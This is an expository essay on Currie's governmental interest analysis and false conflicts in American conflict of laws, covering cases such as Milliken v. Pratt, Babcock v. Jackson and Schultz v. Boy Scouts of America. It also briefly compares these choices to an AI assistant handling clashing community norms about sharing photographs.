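# Governmental interest analysis and false conflicts applied to clashes between community norms

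## When the rules of two communities seem to govern the same case

Governmental interest analysis is an American method for deciding which state's law governs a dispute that touches more than one state. Brainerd Currie, a law professor, set it out in a series of articles that began in 1958. A court that uses the method asks what each state's rule is for and whether the dispute puts that purpose at stake. Currie found that in many disputes only one state's purpose is at stake, so the conflict between the two laws is only apparent. Unwritten rules also differ from group to group, and an AI system that many groups use can run into similar conflicts between them.

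### Choosing between two states' laws

The laws of the fifty American states differ in many particulars. As Southerland (2002) points out in *A Plea for the Proper Use of the Second Restatement of Conflict of Laws*, nothing in the Constitution requires two states even to see the same problem, much less to deal with it in the same way. These differences don't arise in most lawsuits. If all the events and people belong to one state, the court applies that state's law. Vázquez and Bogue (2025), in *Choice of Law as Statutory Interpretation*, call this the purely internal case. The difficulty begins when the events occur in two states, or the parties come from different states, and the two laws disagree on the point in dispute. Choice of law determines which community's rule governs a case connected with more than one community. It is the core of a wider field, the conflict of laws, which also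 covers matters such as the effect of foreign judgments.

Legal scholars in the city states of twelfth-century Italy already wrestled with cases that the rules of two communities seemed to govern, according to the publisher's account of Cavers's *The Choice-of-Law Process* (1965). The problem is also a practical one. Beale (1935) argued in *A Treatise on the Conflict of Laws* that international trade could not go on if traders were at the mercy of unknown requirements in local law.

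Southerland offers an invented case, loosely based on a real one. Two friends who live in Tallahassee, Florida, drive to a concert in Atlanta, Georgia. On the way home, still in Georgia but a mile from the Florida line, the driver carelessly hits a tree and injures his passenger, who sues him in Florida. Under Florida's rule, a driver must pay for injuries he causes by ordinary negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Georgia, in the example, has a "host-guest statute", which lets a guest in a car recover from his host only if the host was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless. Even if the two men agree on every fact of the accident, the outcome depends on which state's rule the court applies, because the passenger wins under Florida's and gets nothing under Georgia's.

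### Forum and domicile

The forum is the court deciding the case, or the state whose court it is. In the example, Florida is the forum because the passenger sued there. Florida law does not necessarily govern the case, because every court has rules, made largely by judges, for when to apply another state's law. A Florida court may well apply Georgia's.

These rules for choosing are part of the forum's own law. From this Beale drew the strict conclusion that only a state's own law has force as law within it, and that when its judges "apply" a foreign rule, they take the rule's content as a fact and use it in a judgment of their own. Because two states may have different rules for choosing, the same accident can be decided differently depending on where the injured person sues. A plaintiff who picks a court for that reason is forum shopping.

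A person's domicile is the state to which he or she legally belongs as a resident. Domicile is more stable than presence, and Beale's treatise separately discusses soldiers, prisoners, students, people travelling for their health, and people with two homes, whose domicile can be in doubt. Everyone must have exactly one domicile. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, domicile serves many of the purposes that nationality serves on the European continent, since the law of the domicile determines a person's status. Both friends in the car are domiciled in Florida, and a trip to a concert does not change that.

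### The place-of-event rule

According to Southerland, American courts chose the governing law by territory for over a hundred and fifty years. They decided property disputes under the law of the place where the property lay, contract disputes under the law of the place where the parties made the contract or were to perform it, and injury claims under the law of the place where the injury occurred. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors that publishes systematic statements of American law, put these rules into the *Restatement of the Conflict of Laws* (1934), now known as the First Restatement. Beale was its principal drafter, or Reporter. The name "place-of-event rule" fits the whole approach, since courts applied the law of the place where the decisive event happened, regardless of that law's purpose.

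A careless act and the harm it causes can occur in different states, so the rule must define which event is decisive. For injuries, the First Restatement defines the "place of wrong" as the state where the last event necessary to make someone liable occurs. For bodily harm, this is the state where the harmful force takes effect on the body. In a poisoning, it is the state where the poison takes effect, even if the poisoner gave the dose elsewhere. For defamation, it is the state where someone communicates the statement.

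Once the court has found the place, it applies that place's law to nearly every question, including whether the plaintiff has suffered a legal injury, whether negligence alone is enough for liability, whether the plaintiff's own carelessness defeats the claim, and how much the defendant owes. In one illustration in the First Restatement, B sues A in state X over a battery that A committed in state Y. X allows damages for mental suffering and Y does not, so B cannot recover them, even in a court of X. In the Tallahassee case, the force took effect on the passenger's body in Georgia, so Georgia's statute governs and he recovers nothing.

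*Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll* (1892) shows how little besides the place of injury counted under the place-of-event rule. W. D. Carroll, a brakeman on freight trains from Birmingham, Alabama, to Meridian, Mississippi, was injured in Mississippi when a link between two cars broke. There was evidence that the link was already defective when the train left Birmingham and that railway employees in Alabama had failed to catch it. Carroll was an Alabama citizen, the railway was an Alabama corporation, and they had made their contract in Alabama. An Alabama statute gave injured workers a claim in such circumstances, but Mississippi law did not. Judge McClellan held that the statute could not help Carroll. No injury had occurred in Alabama, so no claim had arisen there, and the parties' citizenship and domicile were "of no importance" to whether one existed. McClellan read the statute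 as if it expressly covered only injuries received in Alabama. The legislature had written nothing on that point, so he was using the place-of-event rule to fix the statute's reach, the set of people and events to which it applies.

Southerland, a critic of the rule, grants that it is "quick, easy, and painless" and that it makes forum shopping pointless as long as courts everywhere follow it faithfully. Vázquez and Bogue likewise credit the traditional approach with the promise of uniformity, certainty and predictability.

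It also looked neutral. Beale held that law in the common-law world is territorial, so a state's law binds visitors as much as natives, and nobody carries a private law across the border for his own protection. A judge who applies the law of the place has no occasion to prefer local people or local law. According to an essay on Stanford Law School's website, teachers once took this so seriously that the villains of the old conflicts course were narrow-minded judges who insisted on applying the law of their own forum. The approach rested on a theory usually called vested rights, under which the law of the place creates the right at the moment of the last event, and other courts only recognise and enforce it. That is why, under the First Restatement, the law of the place of wrong determines even the amount of damages.

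### The complaint against it

The complaint is that a court following the rule chooses a law without asking what the law says or what it is for. Cavers (1933), in *A Critique of the Choice-of-Law Problem*, compared this to choosing blindfolded. In his example, a married woman under 21 who lives in state A orders books through a travelling salesman, and the publishers accept the order at their office in state B. After paying for some of the books, she changes her mind, and the publishers sue her in state A. The law of A still reflects the days when a wife had no legal existence apart from her husband, and it protects minors from their own bargains. The law of B treats married women, including minors, as capable of contracting. Under the old approach, the court must first find a rule for deciding which state's law governs capacity to contract and use it to choose a state. Only then may it look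 at what that state's law provides.

Cavers thinks it is impossible for a court to find one rule that gives satisfactory results both in this case and in one where the two states' laws are reversed. If the court applies the law of the place of acceptance, the customer must pay, because the publishers accepted her order in B. If the two states' laws were exchanged and every other fact stayed the same, that rule would release her, even though her own state would consider her perfectly able to look after herself.

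Certainty suffered as well, because judges sometimes evaded territorial rules when they disliked the outcome. Southerland describes the "escape devices" courts used to do this while claiming to follow the rules. A judge might, for example, classify an issue as procedural, since a court follows its own law on procedure, or declare the foreign rule contrary to the forum's public policy. Each evasion may have done justice to the parties, but the practice made the rules much less predictable than they looked on paper.

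Even so, Vázquez and Bogue report that about a fifth of American states still follow the traditional approach, as does most of the rest of the world. In *The First Conflicts Restatement Through the Eyes of Old* (2007), Symeonides returned to Beale's work half hoping to find it better than its reputation, but concluded that the bad reputation is generally deserved. He still credits the First Restatement with bringing together a scattered and neglected subject, and with galvanising the critics who later overturned it. Currie, the most influential of those critics, wanted judges to ask what each rule is for, which Cavers's blindfolded court may not ask.

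### Rules that no legislature made

Communities other than states also have rules. A community norm is a standard of conduct that a group's members expect of one another and enforce by approval or disapproval. For example, colleagues may expect a reply to a message by the end of the day, and neighbours may expect quiet on a Sunday morning. No legislature enacts these norms, they are rarely written down, and the penalty for a breach is usually a cold look or some loss of standing.

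Community norms can clash just as laws do. Two members of a religious congregation might join a hiking club for a day's walk. In the congregation, people ask before sharing a photograph of someone. In the club, members add all their pictures to a shared album the same evening and would think it fussy to ask. One of the two tells an AI assistant to sort her photographs and add them to the album, and several show her friend's face. The assistant should post them under the club's norm, but under the congregation's norm someone should ask the friend first.

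A person who belongs to both groups would probably settle this intuitively. The assistant belongs to neither, and it may be serving the club's secretary, members of the congregation and thousands of other groups on the same evening, so it cannot adopt one group's norms as its own without imposing them on the rest. A designer who wanted a certain and neutral rule might well reinvent the place-of-event rule and follow the norm of the setting where the act takes effect, here the club's album. Cavers's complaint would then apply, since the assistant would be following the club's norm without regard to what either norm protects. The rule would also be harder to apply here than to a car accident, where the last event happens at an identifiable place. It is far from obvious where a picture "takes effect" when people in several towns and several groups can open the album.

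Currie's alternative is to ask whose purposes are at stake. Some of these clashes should then disappear, because the case touches the purpose of only one group's norm. In others, both groups will have something at stake, and there may be cases that neither norm's purpose reaches. If most clashes are only apparent, an AI system could respect many communities at once without ranking them. If few are, the method mainly identifies the hard choices.

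Currie built the method for courts and states, and applying it to AI systems and community norms is an extension by analogy. The analogy has obvious weak points. A state has borders, published laws, and courts with authority to interpret them. Each person has exactly one domicile, but the walker with the photographs belongs to both a congregation and a club, and no doubt to a family and a workplace too. The law gives a court the power to bind the parties, but no one has appointed the assistant to judge between the congregation and the club. But the assistant has one advantage over the Florida court, which hears the case only after the accident. The pictures are not yet in the album, so the assistant can suggest asking the friend.

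## How interest analysis finds what a rule is for

Cavers complained that judges chose a law without looking at its content. Currie wanted them to look at the content first, and he worked out how using an old dispute about a family debt.

Sarah Pratt and her husband Daniel lived in Massachusetts. Daniel bought goods on credit from Seth Milliken and his partners, merchants in Portland, Maine, who required Sarah to guarantee his debt. She signed the guaranty at home, and he mailed it to Portland. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Milliken v. Pratt*, a summary for law students, she guaranteed up to $500, and Daniel failed to pay $560.12 for goods he bought in the autumn of 1871. The merchants sued her in Massachusetts.

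When Mrs Pratt signed, Massachusetts did not allow a wife to guarantee her husband's debts, as Chief Justice Gray explained in *Milliken v. Pratt* (1878). Maine did, because its legislature had made a married woman's contracts as binding as a single woman's in 1866, and Chief Justice Appleton held in *Mayo v. Hutchinson* (1870) that this included a promise to pay someone else's debt. Massachusetts gave wives the same power in 1874, after Mrs Pratt signed but before the merchants sued.

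Gray applied the law of the place where the parties made the contract. In his view they completed it only when the merchants received the guaranty in Portland and acted on it. He reasoned that posting a signed contract across a state line was equivalent to carrying it over in person. Maine law therefore governed, and Mrs Pratt had to pay. Gray's reasons were mostly practical. People traded by letter and through agents in other states, and merchants could hardly trade at a distance if they had to find out where every customer lived and what the law there was.

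He considered the purpose of the Massachusetts rule only at the end, as a possible obstacle to applying the law he had already chosen. He noted the view of European jurists that such laws exist to protect wives, and he thought that a state which denied wives all power to contract might have too settled a policy of protecting its own citizens to yield to another state's law. But Massachusetts had already given wives wide powers by 1871 and nearly complete ones since, so he found no public policy against the claim.

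### The steps

In Currie's method, a court first identifies why it is consulting another state's law. Currie limited the method to cases in which the court is looking for the rule that will decide the dispute, because courts sometimes consult foreign law for other reasons. In one of his examples, a New York employee dies at work and his widow claims compensation from his New York employer. The couple married in Italy, so the court may need Italian law to tell whether she was his wife. New York law still decides the claim, and Italy has no stake in how New York compensates industrial accidents.

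For the cases that remain, Currie (1959), in *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws*, set out five steps:

1. The court normally applies the law of the forum, even if the case has foreign elements.
2. If someone suggests that another state's law should govern, the court first works out the policy behind the forum's own rule. It then asks whether the forum's relation to the case gives it a legitimate basis for claiming an interest in applying that policy.
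3. If necessary, the court does the same for the other state's rule.
4. If the forum has no interest and the other state has one, the court applies the other state's law.
5. If the forum has an interest, the court applies the forum's law, even if the other state has an interest too.

If neither state has an interest, the court also applies forum law, simply because that is more convenient. The third step includes the words "if necessary" because a forum interest settles the outcome under the fifth step. A court that stops after finding a forum interest knows which law to apply, but not whether the conflict was false or true.

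In Currie's narrow sense of the word, a state has an "interest" in a case when applying its rule there would serve the rule's purpose. To identify an interest, a judge works out what the rule is meant to achieve and for whom, then checks whether the people or events the rule concerns connect the state to the case.

The Massachusetts rule that released Mrs Pratt was probably meant to keep wives from being drawn into their husbands' debts. The wives the legislature had reason to protect were those who lived in Massachusetts. Mrs Pratt lived there, so applying the rule to her serves its purpose, and Massachusetts has an interest in applying it.

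The purpose of Maine's rule is harder to identify. Appleton wrote only that the legislature had been "gradually enlarging the rights and extending the liabilities of married women", and he left it to the legislature to judge whether this was wise. The rule may have been meant to let wives do business on the same terms as anyone else. If so, it was presumably meant for Maine wives, and Maine has no interest in a guaranty from a woman in Massachusetts. Or it may have been meant for the people who deal with wives, so that a merchant who gives credit on a wife's signature can collect. Milliken's firm was in Portland, so on this reading Maine does have an interest, and the two states' interests conflict. Currie evidently had this second reading in mind, since he thought a case like Mrs Pratt's could present the central problem of the subject.

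Richman (1982), in *Diagramming Conflicts*, offers a way to draw the analysis. He gives each state a column that lists its contacts with the case, its rule, and the policy behind the rule, then draws an arrow from each policy to the contact it concerns. A state has an interest if its arrow stays in its own column, and no interest if the arrow crosses into the other column, because the person or event the policy concerns then belongs to the other state. For *Milliken*, one arrow runs from the protection of wives to Mrs Pratt's home in Massachusetts, and the other from the security of credit to the firm in Portland. Neither crosses, so the case is a true conflict. Richman warns that the drawing does not replace working out the policies, since nobody can place the arrows without them.

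In 1874, before Gray wrote his opinion, Massachusetts gave up the protection that Mrs Pratt needed. To classify the case, a judge using Currie's method would also have to ask whether the old purpose still counted for a promise she made before the change. If it did not, only Maine had an interest, and Currie's method would lead to the same judgment as Gray's.

### Varying the married woman's case

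Married women's contracts were a good subject for an experiment because the facts are few and easy to change. Page's treatise *The Law of Contracts* also reports that they caused by far the most disputes over which state's law decides whether a person can make a contract, and that courts held four inconsistent theories about the answer. Currie's 1958 article "Married Women's Contracts" varied the parties' homes, the place of contracting and the forum, and tabulated the resulting cases. In *Justice Traynor and the Conflict of Laws* (1961), he recalled that the article came out of some two months of full-time work on organising his ideas about method.

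The table below is a simplified reconstruction of Currie's exercise in a different layout. It uses the laws in force when Mrs Pratt signed. It assumes that Massachusetts releases a wife from her promise in order to protect Massachusetts wives, and that Maine holds her to it so that Maine creditors can collect. The last two columns give the outcome under the place-of-event rule.

| Wife's home | Creditor's home | Which state has an interest | Contract made in Massachusetts | Contract made in Maine |
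|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts only | Wife goes free, as Massachusetts intends | Wife pays, which defeats Massachusetts's purpose and serves no purpose of Maine's |
| Massachusetts | Maine | Both | Wife goes free, at the expense of Maine's purpose | Wife pays, at the expense of Massachusetts's purpose |
| Maine | Maine | Maine only | Wife goes free, which defeats Maine's purpose and serves no purpose of Massachusetts's | Wife pays, as Maine intends |
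| Maine | Massachusetts | Neither | Wife goes free, which serves neither purpose | Wife pays, which serves neither purpose |

Suppose, for the top row, that Mrs Pratt had met a Boston merchant in Portland and signed a guaranty for him there. The place-of-event rule would make her pay. She would lose the protection Massachusetts gives its married women, and no Maine creditor would benefit. One of Currie's main objections to the rule was that it can defeat one state's interest without advancing another's. He thought such cases should never have been a problem for the courts. The two laws differ, but the states' interests don't conflict, and the problem arises only because the rule chooses the law by where someone signed.

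Each outcome in the table has two possible forums, which makes sixteen combinations. In two of them, everything is in one state. In six of the other fourteen, only one state has an interest, and the place-of-event rule defeats that interest in four of the six. These counts depend on the two assumed purposes. If Maine's rule also exists to make contracts signed in Maine reliable, whoever signs them, then Maine does have an interest in the Boston merchant's case.

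Always applying the law of the wife's home would avoid some of these results. Wherever she signed, she would not be liable in the top row and would be liable in the third. Currie rejected this rule as commercially inconvenient, presumably for the reason Gray gave, that creditors would have to trace each customer's home. It would also favour the "obsolete" policy over the "progressive" one whenever the two really conflicted, because the wife's home is always the protective state in the second row.

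Judges who followed the traditional rules sometimes sensed that they were overriding a law's real purpose. In *Union Trust Co v. Grosman* (1918), the United States Supreme Court thought it "extravagant" to suppose that a wife's home courts would help her put her property there at risk "simply by stepping across a State line long enough to contract". Currie cites the case as an example of the public-policy exception, one of the escape devices that made the old system unpredictable. In his terms, the Court's worry would be that a wife who signs a contract on a day trip still belongs to the group that her home state set out to protect.

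The place-of-event rule does have an advantage over Currie's method, because it discourages forum shopping. Maine's highest court also found for the creditor in *Bell v. Packard*, a similar promissory-note dispute from about the same time. Under Currie's steps, the forum's law governs whenever both states have an interest or neither has, so the result in the second and fourth rows, which cover eight of the fourteen cases, depends on where the creditor sues. Currie accepted this because he believed that ranking two states' interests was a task for legislatures and beyond the competence of courts.

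### Contacts, governments and private parties

An interest is easily confused with a contact, which is any factual link between a state and a case. Massachusetts had several contacts with the guaranty, since Mrs Pratt lived, signed and was sued there. Only her home is relevant to protecting Massachusetts wives. If a Maine wife had signed the same paper on a visit to Boston, Massachusetts would have had a contact with the case but nobody to protect. Richman points out that others had thought about policies and contacts before Currie. Courts looked at one contact at a time under the First Restatement, and at all of them together under the later centre of gravity theory. Currie's insight was that a contact matters when it links the case to the policy behind a state's rule.

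A state can also have a "governmental interest" in a case without its government wanting one side to win. No government was a party to *Milliken*, and Massachusetts would have had its interest even if no official had ever heard of Mrs Pratt. In *The Disinterested Third State* (1963), Currie discusses an Arizona motorist who injures a Californian in California and then dies. The claim ends with the motorist's death under Arizona law but survives under California law. California might have to support the injured person at public expense, and Currie accepts this as a sound basis for an interest. He calls the interest "a conventionalized one", however, because in a particular case there may be no chance that the state will have to pay anything. The state has an interest if the case is of the kind the rule addresses, whatever the effect on that year's budget.

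Currie also did not expect states to pursue their own advantage ruthlessly. The Constitution limits how far a state may favour its own citizens, and he allowed for what he called "rational altruism". A state may well decide to make local industry bear all the social costs of its business, wherever the harm occurs and whoever the victim is. The purpose of such a rule, and therefore the state's interest, extends beyond the state's own residents.

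The parties' private interests are also distinct from a rule's purpose. Mrs Pratt wanted to keep her money and the merchants wanted theirs. The two sides in any lawsuit have opposing wishes like these, so if they counted, every case would be a true conflict. The Maine wife in the bottom row of the table would welcome the Massachusetts rule, but Massachusetts did not adopt it for her. A rule's protective purpose can even go against what the protected person agreed to. Gray reported the European argument that wives cannot give up the protection of these laws by contract, and on that view Mrs Pratt's willingness to sign does not remove Massachusetts's interest in releasing her.

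### Ordinary interpretation

Legislatures seldom specify which people from other states a rule covers, but Currie thought judges were entitled to decide. He described his second step as "essentially the familiar one of construction or interpretation". Courts already determine how a statute applies in time and to marginal domestic situations, and he thought they could determine in the same way how it applies to cases with foreign elements.

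Before 1874, as Gray noted in *Major v. Holmes* (1878), a wife in Massachusetts could make contracts only about her separate property, business or earnings. Suppose a wife living in Massachusetts owns a bakery and signs a guaranty there for her husband's flour bill, and some of the flour goes into her own bread. It is unclear from the words of the law alone whether the guaranty concerns her business. A judge would probably ask why the legislature set the limit, and if the aim was to keep wives clear of their husbands' debts, would look at whose debt this really was. Currie claims that a judge interprets the rule in the same way when the wife lives in Maine or signs in Portland. The judge is deciding how far the rule reaches, even if nobody in the legislature had thought about Maine.

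Vázquez and Bogue agree that choice of law can be a matter of interpretation, but they deny that this was new. Judges who followed the traditional rules were also filling gaps in statutes, as McClellan did when he confined Alabama's statute to injuries received in Alabama. On their account, only the method of filling the gaps changed. Currie drew on the Legal Process School, a prominent movement at the time, which read statutes in light of their purposes. In a 1961 article, he told judges to give the answer they believed the lawmakers would have given if they had thought of such a case. Many critics doubt that judges can know what the lawmakers would have decided.

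Much also depends on how broadly the judge describes the purpose. Nebraska capped the interest that lenders could charge on small loans. At first it refused to give effect to contracts from other states that allowed somewhat higher rates, but later it accepted them if the other state's law was "similar in principle" to its own. Currie approved because he thought Nebraska's policy was to protect its residents from rates outside a reasonable range, not from paying a cent more than one particular rate, and another state's cap could protect them equally well. He applied the same reasoning to the formalities for making a will. The states' requirements differ in detail but have substantially the same aim, so a will that satisfies one state's formalities may satisfy the policy of all of them.

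Currie wanted judges to use this kind of restraint whenever a broad reading of their own state's policy would create a conflict. His model was *Bernkrant v. Fowler* (1961), in which Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court had to decide how far a California statute reached. The statute protected estates against false claims that the deceased had orally promised to leave someone something in a will. Currie thought a court could reasonably and constitutionally have extended it to every estate under administration in California. Traynor looked at the circumstances, concluded that the statute's purpose did not require so wide a reach, and declined to apply it. This removed the conflict with the law of Nevada, which had no such statute.

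## False conflicts, where only one rule's purpose is at stake

After Justice Traynor's decision in *Bernkrant*, the laws of California and Nevada still differed but no longer conflicted. Currie's followers call this a false conflict, but lawyers also use the term in other ways. *False Conflicts and Faulty Analyses* (George 2004) cites a 1967 *California Law Review* note in which Peter Westen found at least seven meanings.

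Southerland's two friends from Tallahassee illustrate the main ones. If Georgia had no guest statute, the two states' laws would be the same, and the injured passenger would win under either. If the driver had been drunk and speeding, the laws would differ but presumably give the same result, because Georgia's statute in the example lets a guest recover for gross negligence. Some lawyers call both of these false conflicts. In Currie's sense, however, a conflict is false when the laws differ and the choice between them affects the outcome, but only one state has an interest in the case.

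The argument for interest analysis rests on Currie's sense of "false conflict", in which only one law's purpose is at stake. A court doesn't need to choose between two laws, or consider their purposes, if both lead to the same judgment. When the choice decides who wins, the court has to choose, and Currie claims it can do so by considering the laws' purposes.

Even when two states' laws match, a court may need to analyze them. *Questions on False Conflicts*, a handout for law students, asks whether a court can skip the choice between identical laws, using the example of *Marie v. Garrison*. In that case, both Missouri and New York had a statute of frauds, a law requiring certain contracts to be in writing. Two such statutes can share an aim but differ on a point that matters, such as whether a judge regards them as procedural.

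### Babcock v. Jackson

On 16 September 1960, Georgia Babcock left Rochester, New York, with her friends Mr and Mrs William Jackson for a weekend in Canada. In Ontario, Mr Jackson apparently lost control of the car, which ran off the highway into a stone wall, seriously injuring Babcock. After returning home, she sued him for negligence. New York law allowed a passenger to recover damages from a negligent driver. Under an Ontario statute, a driver was not liable for any injury to a passenger unless he carried passengers as a business.

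The trial court applied the place-of-event rule and dismissed Babcock's claim, and the first appeal court affirmed. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), the New York Court of Appeals reversed by five votes to two. Judge Fuld, writing for the majority, looked for the purpose of each law.

New York's purpose was to make a careless driver compensate his guest. Fuld had no doubt about this because the legislature had repeatedly refused to pass a guest statute, citing bills from 1930, 1935 and 1960. The guest and host both lived in New York, so applying the rule to them served its purpose.

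Fuld found that Ontario's statute was meant to prevent passengers from making fraudulent claims "in collusion with the drivers, against insurance companies". A driver has little reason to resist a friend's claim if his insurer will pay it, and he may even help invent one. Fuld thought it obvious that the Ontario legislature was worried about frauds on Ontario defendants and their insurers. Jackson kept his car in New York and had undoubtedly insured it there. Any fraud by him and Miss Babcock would therefore have been against a New York company, and Ontario had no more reason to care about that than if the car had crashed somewhere else. Fuld concluded that Ontario had "no conceivable interest" in denying her a remedy.

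Ontario therefore lost nothing when the New York judges declined to apply its statute. No Ontario driver or insurer had to pay, and Ontario's courts could go on dismissing guests' claims against Ontario hosts. Applying the statute would have denied a New Yorker the compensation that New York law was meant to give her.

Judge Van Voorhis, dissenting, accused the majority of extending New York's law beyond its borders. He asked what would happen if a car carried passengers from several states, some of which barred guests' suits altogether while others required gross negligence. Under Fuld's approach, friends with identical injuries from the same crash might well recover different amounts. That is a drawback, though the place-of-event rule has a similar problem. Under that rule, Miss Babcock's rights against Jackson would have changed at the Canadian border, and Fuld objected that the rights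 of a guest and host should not "vary and shift" as the car moves.

### Three states, two of which agree

Steven Pfau from Connecticut and Bruce Trent from New Jersey met as students at Parsons College in Iowa. In April 1966, Trent was driving Pfau to Missouri for a weekend when he missed a curve in Iowa and hit an oncoming car. The crash injured Pfau and the Iowa family in the other car, Joseph Davis, who was driving, and his wife and child. Trent's car belonged to his father's company and had a New Jersey insurer. Under Iowa's guest statute, Pfau could recover only if Trent had been drunk or reckless.

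In *Pfau v. Trent Aluminum Co* (1970), Justice Proctor of the Supreme Court of New Jersey compared the facts with the purposes that Iowa's own courts had attributed to Iowa's guest statute. Those purposes were to reduce litigation over lifts, protect Good Samaritans who offer them, prevent ingratitude by guests, and prevent both suits by hitchhikers and collusive suits that raise insurance rates. Pfau was not suing in an Iowa court and was not a hitchhiker. The host and the insurer came from New Jersey, and the allegedly ungrateful guest came from Connecticut. Proctor therefore concluded that Iowa had no interest in the case.

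That left Connecticut, which had long since repealed its guest statute, and New Jersey, which held a host to ordinary care. Proctor called the case a false conflict, combining two meanings of the term. Iowa's law differed from the others, but the case did not involve its purposes. Connecticut's and New Jersey's laws were the same, so the court did not have to decide whether New Jersey had an interest. Proctor was unsure whether it did, though perhaps a state wants its drivers to meet its own standard of care, whoever their passengers are. He thought that if Connecticut had still had a guest statute, there might have been a true conflict between its policy and New Jersey's.

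The defendants also argued that Pfau should not do better in New Jersey, in the name of Connecticut's interest, than he would in Connecticut itself. Connecticut's courts still followed the place-of-event rule, so they would probably have applied Iowa's statute and denied him recovery. Proctor was not certain they would have ruled that way, but his main answer was that the place-of-event rule aims at simplicity and uniformity, and so does not show whether Connecticut wants injured guests to be compensated. This answer is consistent with Currie's method, but it means that the New Jersey judges served Connecticut's interest by disregarding what Connecticut's own judges would probably have done.

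Proctor relied partly on *Reich v. Purcell* (1967), a California case in which Traynor considered the laws of three states. An Ohio mother and one of her children died in Missouri in a collision with a Californian's car. Missouri capped damages for such deaths at $25,000, while Ohio and California had no cap. Traynor found that Missouri had no substantial interest in extending its cap to travellers from states without one, and that only Ohio, the family's home, had an interest. The same reasoning therefore applies whether a rule limits damages or bars them completely.

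### Changing the purpose of the guest statute

Fuld's result in *Babcock* depends on the purpose he assumed for the guest statute, and two years later his own court assumed a different purpose for such a law. In *Dym v. Gordon* (1965), as Proctor recounts, one New Yorker at summer school in Colorado was driving another when they collided with another car. The driver's car was insured in New York, as in *Babcock*, but the judges voted four to three to apply Colorado's guest statute. They thought it was meant partly to prevent fraud and ingratitude, but also to give people in other cars priority in a negligent driver's assets. A driver may have too little money and insurance to pay everyone injured, and if the guest cannot sue, more remains for the others.

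If Ontario's statute had this second purpose, whether the conflict in Miss Babcock's case is false depends on what Jackson's car hit. It hit a wall, so nobody else had a claim on his money, and the conflict is still false. If it had hit an Ontario family's car, any money she recovered might have reduced what the family received. Ontario would then have had an interest in barring her suit and New York in allowing it, so the conflict would have been true.

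The table below applies several possible purposes to *Babcock*. The first four come from Fuld's opinion, Iowa's courts and the *Dym* majority. The last is a hypothetical extension of Iowa's purpose of protecting people who offer lifts.

| Assumed purpose of Ontario's statute | Whom or what it concerns | Does Ontario have an interest in *Babcock*? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent collusion against insurers | Ontario insurers and drivers | No, the car had New York insurance |
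| Protect hosts from ungrateful guests | Ontario hosts | No, Jackson lived in New York |
| Leave money for people in other cars | Ontario residents whom the driver injures | No, but yes if he had injured an Ontario family |
| Reduce litigation | Ontario courts | No, but yes if she had sued in Ontario |
| Encourage lifts on Ontario's roads | Anyone who drives there | Yes |

Only the last purpose makes the conflict true on the actual facts. That purpose is not very plausible for a trip that friends planned in Rochester, since Ontario's statute can hardly have influenced Jackson's invitation. But the statute's wording fits all five purposes, so a judge needs other evidence to choose among them.

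The judges who rejected *Dym* argued mostly about that evidence. Fuld, who dissented, found no sign that Colorado's courts or legislature had ever mentioned priority for people in other cars. In *Tooker v. Lopez* (1969), in which the New York court abandoned *Dym*, Judge Keating added that he saw no reason for a statute meant to save the driver's money for others to let a guest share it after proving a worse degree of negligence. This is a good argument about Colorado's statute, which made an exception for extreme misconduct, but it does not apply to the Ontario statute in *Babcock*, which had no such exception.

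In *Pfau*, the other car did carry an injured local family, but their claims had been settled. Proctor refused to attribute to Iowa a purpose it had never expressed. He added that, if Iowa had expressed one, a court could have protected the family directly by giving their judgment priority over the guest's.

Fuld's evidence for the purpose of Ontario's statute was not strong. He took that purpose, preventing fraud against insurers, from a survey of Canadian legislation in a law journal. Richman notes that when the same court considered an Ontario guest statute in *Neumeier v. Kuehner* (1972), it said the purpose was to protect hosts from ungrateful guests. Either purpose leads to the same result in *Babcock*, because the insurer and the host were both from New York. If Jackson had driven a car insured in Ontario, Ontario would have had an interest under the anti-fraud purpose but not under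 the host-protection purpose.

### Conduct and loss

Fuld limited his decision. If the dispute had been about whether Jackson drove carefully enough, he would have looked to Ontario's law, and he thought it "almost unthinkable" to look anywhere else. A speed limit is meant to govern everyone on a state's roads, so the state's interest depends on where someone drives. A rule that determines who pays after an accident concerns the victim, the wrongdoer and their insurers, so where those parties are based matters more.

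New York's judges later turned this into a distinction between conduct-regulating and loss-allocating rules, which Judge Simons explained in the New York Court of Appeals' *Schultz v. Boy Scouts of America* (1985). Conduct-regulating rules set standards of behaviour, such as the rules of the road. The place where someone acts has the stronger claim to apply its standards, because people there rely on them and enforcing them warns others. Loss-allocating rules distribute the cost of an admitted wrong, for example by limiting damages, granting immunity from suit, or making one person pay for another's negligence. For these, Simons preferred the law of the state where both parties are domiciled, because they have accepted the benefits and burdens of belonging to it.

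In effect, this is a shortcut for identifying interests. Once judges have classified the rule, they know whether to look at the place or at the parties' homes. But some rules fit both classes. Van Voorhis noticed this in 1963, when 29 states required an injured guest to show gross negligence or something close to it. That requirement could be a standard of driving, which would make the place decisive, or a limit on who pays. Fuld treated it as a limit on who pays, and said in a footnote that New York law would still have governed if Ontario had required gross negligence. On that view, Southerland's injured passenger would recover under Florida law.

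*Schultz* was a much harder test, because the distinction worked against the victims. Richard and Margaret Schultz lived in New Jersey with their sons Richard, 13, and Christopher, 11. The parents alleged that Edmund Coakeley, a Franciscan brother who was the boys' teacher and scoutmaster, sexually abused them on trips to a New York scout camp in 1978, that he continued to abuse Christopher in New Jersey, and that Christopher killed himself the following year because of the abuse. They sued the Boy Scouts of America and the Franciscan order for negligently hiring and supervising Coakeley. New Jersey gave charities immunity from negligence suits by people who benefited from their work, but New York had abolished charitable immunity long before.

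Simons applied New Jersey's immunity, and the family lost. He classified immunity as a loss-allocating rule and treated the Boy Scouts as a New Jersey organisation because its headquarters were there at the time. New Jersey had weighed the interests of charities against those of their victims, and it granted immunity to encourage charitable work in the state. There was no evidence that New York doctors had gone unpaid or that the family would need public support from New York. Simons accepted that liability might deter future wrongdoing in New York, but he gave this little weight because none of the parties lived there.

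He also had a broader reason: if courts consistently apply the law of the parties' common home, a plaintiff gains little by suing elsewhere, and nobody can accuse judges of favouring their own state's law or the injured party. *Babcock* and *Pfau* had both allowed recovery, under either the judges' own law or law that matched it. A method that produced only such results would look like a preference for plaintiffs. In *Schultz* the judges declined to apply their own law and rejected the victims' claim, which is some evidence that the principle was sincere.

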